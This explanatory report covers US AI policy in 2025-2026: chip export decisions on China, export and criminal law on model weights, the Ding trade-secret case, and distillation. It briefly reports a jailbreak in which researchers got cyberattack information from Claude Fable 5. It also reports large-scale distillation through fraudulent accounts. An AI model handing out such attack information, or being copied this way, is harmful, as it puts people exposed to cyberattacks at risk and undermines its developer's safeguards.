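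The H20 ban lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences to sell the chip. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the decision by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026). He also linked the decision to a trade deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. Biden's officials had insisted that the chip controls were not negotiable.

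In August 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of the company's revenue from AI chips sold in China in return for export licences, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. AMD accepted the same terms. The legal basis was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, partly because Beijing discouraged companies from buying them, so the government's share for that quarter would be about $7.5 million.

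### Refusing the B30A, approving the H200

Nvidia also designed the B30A to sell to China. The chip belongs to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, and has half the processing power of Nvidia's B300. Trump said in August 2025 that he might allow a weakened Blackwell, but by November the administration had decided against it. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, confirms that Nvidia asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips and did not get it.

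On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China in exchange for a 25 per cent surcharge. He had told President Xi about the decision, and Xi responded favourably, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. AMD got the same terms for its MI325X.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (TB/s) | Decision on sales to China |
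| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Ban in April 2025, reversal in July |
| Nvidia B30A (planned) | About 30,000 | 4.0 | Refusal in autumn 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4.8 | Approval in December 2025 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6.0 | Approval in December 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 12,000 | 3.2 | None needed (Chinese chip, for comparison) |

The Huawei figures are based on a comparison by AI Frontiers, in which the H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth than the 910C. The difference may be larger in practice. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the 910C at 60 per cent of the performance of an H100, which has the same processor as the H200.

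### The conditions of January 2026

BIS turned the announcement into a regulation with the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January. Until then BIS had presumed it would deny a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It now considers applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X's TPP is less than half a per cent below the limit, so BIS evidently set the limit to fit products that already existed. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which prevents Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit just under the limit, as it did with the A800 and the H20.

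The remaining conditions fall on the seller and the buyer:

- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- The buyer must check who its own customers are and keep out anyone whom the export rules bar. The application has to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
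- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test samples from every shipment, on American soil, before export.

The testing condition also helps the government raise revenue. It requires the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, to enter the United States before they go on to China. The rule coincided with a 25 per cent tariff on the H200 and similar chips, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). The government could therefore collect Trump's surcharge as an import duty, which the Constitution allows, and avoid the legal problem raised by the 15 per cent deal.

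BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad. Alibaba could therefore get an H200 licence for a data centre in Hangzhou but would normally be refused one for a data centre in Malaysia. This difference is hard to justify if the worry is how Alibaba uses the chips, since an American ally or partner can inspect a data centre in Malaysia more easily than anyone can inspect one in Hangzhou.

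Estimates of how many sales the 50 per cent cap allows vary widely, because Nvidia does not publish how many H200s it has shipped to American customers. AI Frontiers estimates that the rule could allow as many as 2 million, while the Effective Altruism Forum post uses a figure of about 900,000.

### Chips approved and chips delivered

Export licence records are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the records for AI chips. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026.

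| Buyer | Chips approved |
| --- | --- |
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | About 150,000 |
| DiDi | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All buyers | 879,868 |

The ByteDance and DiDi figures, from Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026), combine Nvidia and AMD chips. BIS approved 8 per cent of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba requested, as Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. It approved everything Tencent, Baidu and BYD requested. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent to its list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. It added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June 2026, after the approvals. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Korea JoongAng Daily in *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips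 to Chinese firms* that he doubted the Commerce Department had carried out any serious security review.

Far fewer chips reached China. By mid-May, the US had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first sizeable deliveries in the summer, roughly 10,000 chips each, Tom's Hardware reports in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By then Beijing was the main obstacle, because it approved each purchase separately and let in only small numbers.

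By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Nvidia's accounts suggest that it had been paid for only a small part of them. It reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. In the quarter before, according to Eastland and Ford, it reported that these sales were less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 chips. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped the shipments. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason, but Huang had resigned the week before, and the day before the announcement BIS had announced a rule against Chinese use of chips abroad.

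The approvals are good evidence of what the US government was willing to sell, but not of how much compute China gained. By autumn 2026, China had probably gained some tens of thousands of H200s through legal channels.

### The case for selling

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler justified controlled sales of the H200 by saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The argument depends on CUDA, the Nvidia programming platform for which most AI developers write their software. Moving a large training project to another company's chips takes months and often goes wrong. As long as Chinese engineers use CUDA, Huawei's chips are less attractive to them, and the United States can threaten to cut off supplies in a crisis. If they have to leave CUDA, they will improve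 Huawei's software, which Huawei may later sell around the world.

DeepSeek's experience shows how strong the dependence on Nvidia is. It repeatedly tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. But this happened while the American government was restricting sales, so the dependence evidently persists even under substantial restrictions. If Chinese labs struggle to train on Huawei's chips, H200s also relieve their worst shortage.

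Selling Nvidia chips to China would slow Huawei only if Huawei lost customers to Nvidia, but in 2026 production limited Huawei's sales. According to a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei accelerators and was allocated 16,000. A company that can fill so little of an order doesn't lose revenue when its customers also buy some H200s. The argument that sales slow Huawei would be stronger once Huawei can make enough chips to compete for customers, but even then Beijing could reserve part of the market for Huawei.

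Another argument for selling to China is that the sales fund American research. Nvidia once had about 95 per cent of China's advanced chip market, which Huang estimated would be worth $50 billion in 2026, or $12.5 billion a quarter. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October was $115.8 billion, so winning the whole Chinese market would add about 11 per cent. The gain is smaller if Nvidia is short of factory capacity, because American or European customers would otherwise have bought the chips it sells in China. The January rule forbids diverting chips from American customers in this way, so sales that comply with it are more likely to bring in extra money, but there will also be fewer of them.

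### Quantity in place of quality

Supporters of the H200 decision stressed that the chip was old. By late 2026 it was two generations behind Nvidia's newest line. Critics answered that developers train models on thousands of chips together, so a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more.

The chips' specifications support the critics' case. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which 2.3 H200s match on paper. An H200 draws up to 700 watts and a B200 about 1,000, so the H200s need around 60 per cent more electricity for the same work. They also need more cables and switches, and lose some computing time to the extra network traffic. These drawbacks make the H200s more expensive to run but would not stop a large company with access to cheap power from using them. AI Frontiers notes that many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still run on H200s.

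If all the chips that BIS approved were H200s or MI325Xs, they would amount to at least 880,000 H100 equivalents, more than the largest data centre in the world held in May 2026. The Effective Altruism Forum post cites an average estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. Another 700,000 to 900,000 from Nvidia would roughly triple the compute that Chinese companies could add that year. The post adds that Huawei does not plan to release the Ascend 960, a chip close to the H200, until the end of 2027, so the sales would give China that performance almost two years early.

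Members of Congress opposed the sales from the start. At a House hearing in January 2026, Mast warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell to it freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). The expert witnesses doubted that China was about to take the lead, but they also expected American chips to help its AI and military programmes. A week later, Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict such exports, with most of its Republicans in favour despite opposition from the Republican White House, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports.

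### Pegging sales to China's own chips

AI Frontiers proposes a compromise that would let American firms sell China chips no better than the best that Chinese firms make in commercial quantities. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei for customers, but advances in American chip design would no longer improve the chips China can buy. Based on the figures in the table above, the H200 would not qualify, at least until Huawei produces something like the Ascend 960 in volume. The H20 is harder to classify because it has only a fifth of the 910C's processing power but faster memory.

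The proposal would also limit the number of chips, so that total American compute stays a fixed multiple of total Chinese compute. If U is the American stock, C the Chinese stock and r the target ratio, the most that American firms could sell is:

S = U/r − C

AI Frontiers estimates the present ratio at between 9 and 12 to 1 and suggests a target of about 8 or 9. If the United States has 10 million H100 equivalents and China has 1 million, a target of 9 to 1 would permit sales of about 110,000 more. Selling 2 million H200s, AI Frontiers' upper estimate of what the January rule could allow, would lower the ratio to 3.3 to 1.

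This is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022. If both countries' stocks triple every year, a ratio of 9 to 1 keeps China two years behind the United States. Anyone who shares Sullivan's aim will object that the lead could be larger. The reply is that a government already committed to selling chips needs some limit, and one based on the number of H200s in America doesn't account for how much compute China has.

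C is hard to measure. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Estimates of smuggling are no more certain. In the example above, a true ratio of 12 to 1 would mean that China has 830,000 H100 equivalents and could buy another 280,000 under a 9 to 1 target. If the true ratio is already 9 to 1, China could buy none, so the uncertainty is as large as the whole allowance. A mistake would last for years because the chips would keep working after officials corrected the estimate.

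John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, has proposed a stricter version. The intelligence agencies would estimate the ratio once a year, and sales would stop whenever it fell below 10 to 1. AI Frontiers doubts that the agencies are suited to the job and warns that each error in an annual estimate would lead to a year of wrong decisions. Stopping and restarting sales would also undermine the dependence argument, since a Chinese company has little reason to commit to a supplier that might have to cut it off the next year.

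Any such ratio would have to include chips that need no licence. According to CNA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a total list price of over $35 billion. These cards are a weaker product that complies with the export rules, and the 50 per cent cap in the January rule does not apply to them.

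## Model weights in export law and criminal law

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), which capped chip exports country by country, also put AI model weights under American export control for the first time. The Bureau reasoned that much of a model's value lies in its weights, because rivals can often look up or reconstruct the rest, and that a thief who obtains the weights can instantly send copies anywhere in the world.

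### The control on closed weights

BIS gave the new control the classification number 4E091. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, it applied to "closed" weights, meaning those the developer has not published, and only if the model had taken at least 10²⁶ operations to train. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed would need about nine and a half months to perform that many operations. Grok 4 took roughly five times as many. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a twenty-fifth of the threshold, although V3 was not far behind the best American models of a few months earlier. As capable models come to need less compute to train, a fixed limit on training compute misses more of them.

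BIS exempted open weights, since requiring a licence for a file anyone can download achieves nothing. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, even if they were above the threshold. The second exemption was sensible, but it let foreign developers raise the American limit by releasing stronger open models. If BIS had been enforcing 4E091 in July 2026, Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 would have exempted every closed American model weaker than K3.

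Companies based in the United States or an allied country could still send controlled weights to most of the world without a licence, but not to countries under a US arms embargo. Customers abroad could keep using the models over the internet because BIS added no restrictions on API access.

The control therefore mostly governed where companies stored their own weights. Because thieves would not apply for a licence, any protection against theft came from the security conditions that BIS attached to storing weights abroad. But 4E091 also created another possible criminal charge. Wilfully exporting a controlled item without a licence carries up to 20 years in prison under the Export Control Reform Act, and prosecutors do not have to prove that a foreign government would benefit.

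### Unenforced but still on the books

In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework and promised to rescind it. The framework was still law a year later, though some later accounts, including Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, treat it as rescinded. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

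The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, then reviewed the policy of not enforcing the framework at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO's decision of 12 May, found that the framework remained legally in effect. Commerce had told GAO that the framework would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department finished a new rule. GAO also found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to both houses of Congress.

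The law firm Pillsbury notes that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so a later administration could in principle pursue exports made while BIS was not enforcing the rule. The risk is probably small for a company that relied on a public announcement, but Pillsbury still advises exporters of covered weights to check their transactions against the framework.

### The Fable letter

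Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later it received a letter from the Commerce Department. By Anthropic's account, the letter ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and another new model, Mythos 5, for foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic cannot reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

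Commerce sent an "is-informed" letter instead of using 4E091. BIS uses these letters to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. They take effect immediately, without a draft or public comment. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model gives answers its developer meant it to refuse. Amazon researchers had used Fable to get information about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

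Commerce's authority depended on what counts as an export. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, American law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a "deemed export". For example, a company in San Francisco that lets an Indian engineer on a work visa open a file of controlled technology has exported that technology to India. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally left deemed exports out of its controls on emerging technology because of the effect on American business.

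Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers weights the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would have applied only to Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the jailbreak. Customers receive only the model's answers, and according to Harvard Law Review, it is doubtful that this counts as a "release" of the model. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release of a technology, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

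Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to release because customers can distil it. But the law does not treat ordinary software this way. The deemed-export rule covers only source code, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards to it from a finished program. Rozenshtein suggests instead treating individual answers as controlled technology if they contain information needed for, say, a cyberattack tool. This would support blocking dangerous answers, but the letter covered both models as a whole. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that its members did not think existing law covered it.

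The letter's stated basis was also weak. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in particular countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted foreigners of every nationality and identified no military-intelligence use.

The restriction lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic announced that Fable would return worldwide the next day. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear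 what Anthropic had changed, particularly to prevent access by foreign nationals. The government dropped a ban on all foreign users without any visible new check on who they were, so the restriction looks more like pressure in a safety dispute than an attempt to slow China.

### Are weights speech?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected to the Fable letter on constitutional grounds. In the 1990s, EFF fought export controls on encryption software and helped establish that "code is speech", protected by the First Amendment. It argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns, especially when officials act without clear standards.

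The main precedent for treating code as protected speech is limited. The State Department had refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, publish an encryption algorithm. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999 because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. It expressly did not decide whether object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, has the same protection. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled first. Other appeals courts have since protected source code too, though in 2001 one of them upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs.

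Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, concludes that weights resemble object code. Even an expert cannot learn what a model does by reading its billions of numbers, and people share weights to run them, seldom to express an idea. Rozenshtein also rejects the argument that sharing weights is speech because it is the best way to explain a model. The paper cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's reply that handing someone a padlock is also the best way to explain the padlock, but this does not make a padlock speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights.

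This seems right about weights, but it doesn't settle the Fable case, because the letter cut off use of a running model. Rozenshtein accepts that stopping people from using a model may violate their rights, just as a ban on a video game would, whatever the status of the game's code. Mark and Scher think a system for approving models before release could survive in court, but that Congress would first have to pass a law creating it, whereas the Fable letter was a private letter to one company.

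Free speech would matter most if the government tried to stop an American developer from publishing its own model. BIS avoided that dispute in 2025 by exempting open weights from its controls. Prosecuting an employee who steals a company's secret weights raises hardly any free speech concerns.

### Two offences in one statute

Copyright may offer little protection against copying a model. It requires a human author, and *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that weights may not qualify, because a training process produces them with little direct human authorship. American companies rely more on trade secret law, which protects information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The weights of a closed model fit this description well. Downloading Kimi K3 is not trade secret theft,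 because its weights are published.

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret or to copy, download or send one without permission. Copying secret weights is therefore already a federal crime, even if the thief leaves the original file in place. The act's two offences differ mainly in what prosecutors must prove about the defendant's intentions. The table adds the export offence for comparison.

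| Offence | What the defendant must have intended or known | Maximum prison term per count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of trade secrets | That someone other than the owner would gain economically and the owner would be harmed | 10 years |
| Economic espionage | That the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent or a "foreign instrumentality" | 15 years |
| Unlicensed export of a controlled item | That the export was unlawful; nobody has to benefit | 20 years |

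Economic espionage also carries a fine of up to $5 million per count, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026).

### The case of Linwei Ding

Ding came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he took more than 500 of them over roughly a year. They described Google's AI chips, its data centre hardware and the software that runs them when Google trains large models, but the case did not involve model weights.

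Several months after the uploads began, a young Chinese company called Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer. He visited the company in late 2022 and began joining investor meetings. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and told potential backers that it needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Google did not know about either company. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used Ding's identification card at Google to make him appear to be at work. Ding resigned in December 2023, and police arrested him in March 2024.

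Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. At a hearing in April 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that the government would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports.

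In August Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions. He ruled that no rational jury could have found beyond reasonable doubt that between May 2022 and April 2023 Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The seven theft convictions stood because, for those charges, the intended benefit could go to anyone, including Ding himself.

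On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000, and gives his fine as $2,500. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives the fine as $25,000. The theft counts alone carried a maximum of 70 years, and his lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding is appealing against the theft convictions, and the Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage convictions.

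### Proving that a government would benefit

According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, prosecutors usually prove intent to help a foreign state through payments, messages or a documented relationship. Much of this evidence is likely to be in the foreign country, where an American court cannot order anyone to hand it over. The timing also weakened the case against Ding, because his clearest link to the Chinese state was an application to a government-backed talent programme in late 2023, months after the period in the charges. A thief may also take files first and look for a buyer later, in which case there may be no plan to help a government.

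Ding's case was not unusual. *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions* (Ritti, 2026) draws on the news service MLex's analysis of nearly three decades of cases and finds that prosecutors have often struggled to prove what turns ordinary theft into espionage.

The statute also lets prosecutors prove benefit to a "foreign instrumentality" instead of a foreign government. This includes companies, but only those that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A state-owned chipmaker would easily qualify, but a start-up with private investors might not, even if it hoped for state money.

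The Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act would remove this hurdle in cases involving China. Senators John Cornyn and Tom Cotton and Representative John Moolenaar introduced it on 20 July 2026, a month before Chhabria's ruling. The bill would treat any organisation based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as a foreign instrumentality, according to the Office of Senator John Cornyn's *Cornyn, Cotton, Moolenaar Introduce Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act* (2026). The present test would still apply to organisations based elsewhere. Prosecutors would still have to show that the defendant intended or knew that such an organisation would benefit. That would be far easier in a case like Ding's, at least for files taken after the job offer from Rongshu.

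The sponsors argue that no company in China is truly private, because Chinese security law obliges all of them to serve the state. The Chinese government can demand a company's help, but that power is not the same as control. The bill would make espionage convictions easier partly by changing the definition of espionage, so that prosecutors would not have to show that the government had used its power or that the defendant expected it to. An engineer who stole files to get rich in Shanghai would face 15 years a count, compared with 10 for one who did so in Singapore. As the sponsors describe it, the definition would even cover the Chinese subsidiary of an American company.

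### The Hawley bill and a separate crime for weights

Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, is much broader. It would ban Americans from exporting AI technology to China, importing it from China, or doing AI research with Chinese organisations. Breaking the trade bans would carry the Export Control Reform Act's penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Unlike the Cornyn bill, which requires a stolen secret, Hawley's would punish exchanges to which both sides agree. Read literally, its import ban could make it a crime to download the weights that DeepSeek gives away. That would deprive American researchers of a useful model without taking anything from DeepSeek.

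Neither bill would make copying model weights a separate crime. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reviewed four export-control bills in 2026, and none of them would do so either. They concern chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access. Bills against distillation would punish that practice rather than the copying of weights.

A separate offence for copying model weights could spare prosecutors from having to prove that the weights are trade secrets. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents he took were not, but prosecutors would probably win that argument over weights anyway, since few company secrets are as valuable or as closely guarded. A larger problem is that trade secret theft carries at most ten years in prison, and the 15-year maximum for economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. Enforcing 4E091 would do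 much to solve this without a new law, because sending covered weights to China would then be an export crime whoever benefited.

### What a longer sentence adds

A simple model of deterrence multiplies the punishment by the chance of receiving it:

expected penalty = P(identified) × P(within reach of a court) × P(convicted) × sentence

No plausible prison sentence makes up for a probability of punishment close to zero, as two examples with invented probabilities illustrate. Suppose an engineer in California has a 50 per cent chance of being identified and convicted, and would get one year. The expected penalty is six months. It rises to nine months if the sentence is increased to 18 months, or if the probability rises to 75 per cent. Suppose also that a hacker in China has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever standing trial in America. A 15-year sentence gives the hacker an expected penalty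 of about five and a half days, and a 20-year sentence about seven days.

The formula gives certainty and severity equal weight. Criminologists have generally found that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence, which strengthens the case for detection. Ding's sentence also casts doubt on the value of higher maximums. Chhabria imposed less than 2 per cent of the prison time the law allowed on the theft counts, so a higher limit would not by itself have kept Ding in prison any longer.

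A thief can gain a great deal by stealing a model, because he avoids the cost of training it. IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* reports that Tom Lyons, a former government official whose organisation helps companies guard against theft, told the hearing in April 2026 that the act's penalties were "a small tax relative to the benefit received". He wanted higher penalties and bounties for whistleblowers. The bounties look like the better idea, because they give colleagues who notice something odd a reason to report it, which increases the chance of catching the thief. If a government orders the theft, however, the person who carries it out risks prison, but the government still keeps the model.

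The United States has begun to use sanctions against people beyond the reach of American courts. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, passed in January 2023, requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security or the economy. The government first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian broker of hacking tools, according to National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions*.

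On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus, along with three of its affiliates, saying that MiraclePlus had funded Zhisuan in return for a stake. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said the sanctions came without warning. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI has "nothing to do with" stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

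Sanctions of this kind could make Chinese investors more careful about engineers who boast of what they know about Google. Investors with foreign partners and bank accounts have much more to lose from sanctions than an intelligence service does. The drawback is that MiraclePlus was punished without a trial for an investment it says it never made.

### Better locks

Security measures can protect weights wherever the thief lives. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights described 38 kinds of attack, from bribing an employee to exploiting unknown software flaws, and set out five levels of security. The first should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and most insiders, and the fifth is meant to withstand the most capable states' most determined attacks. RAND advised companies to keep weights on a small number of guarded systems, give fewer people access and test their defences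 with simulated attacks. It concluded that defending against the strongest states would take years of further investment.

Leading models are large, which makes their weights slower to steal. If a company limits all traffic leaving the servers that hold the weights to ten megabits a second, copying a file as large as Kimi K3's takes more than 14 days instead of a few hours, so its security staff have time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. Such limits are practical because a model's answers are short pieces of text that use very little bandwidth.

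Ding's thefts would have been harder to stop that way. According to his indictment, he spent about a year pasting material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them. Five hundred documents also contain far less data than a model. Security is therefore a better answer to the theft of weights than to the theft of research secrets. Criminal law matters more for research secrets, since the thief is often an employee living where the police can arrest them.

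Restricting access by nationality is a poor substitute for such measures. A strict deemed-export control on weights would keep many foreign researchers away from the models they build, and Rozenshtein expects American companies would lose talent they need. The control would not have applied to Ding, who was already a permanent resident when he began.

Companies have their own reasons to protect weights, but these probably aren't strong enough, because a lab pays for all of its security and loses research time to it, while part of the damage from a theft falls on the country. This is an argument for government help or binding standards. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly have proposed the mildest version of such help, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. According to the Indiana radio station WIBC, the bill would require the National Security Agency to write a security playbook covering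 threats, defences and supply chains, but companies would not have to follow it.

At the April hearing, Hawley questioned whether the government should help these companies at all, when their stated aim is to build machines that could replace millions of American workers. Mandatory security standards would address that objection better than longer prison sentences would, because the companies would pay for most of the protection themselves.

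## The dispute over distillation in 2026

Even if an AI company keeps its model's weights secure, a competitor can become a customer, save the model's answers, and train its own model on them. In 2026 the leading American labs, and then the US government, accused Chinese developers of doing this with millions of questions sent through thousands of disguised accounts. American law did not clearly forbid the practice, so members of Congress wrote bills to punish it.

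### The labs' reports of February

In a 12 February memo to lawmakers, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). OpenAI said the activity continued in new forms despite its efforts to stop it, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Google described an attempt to clone Gemini with more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*.

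Anthropic published the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), on 23 February. The company does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. But it reported that three Chinese labs had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them run by resellers.

| Company | Exchanges | What the questions aimed at | How Anthropic identified the company |
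| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision | Request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure and timing that matched its product plans |

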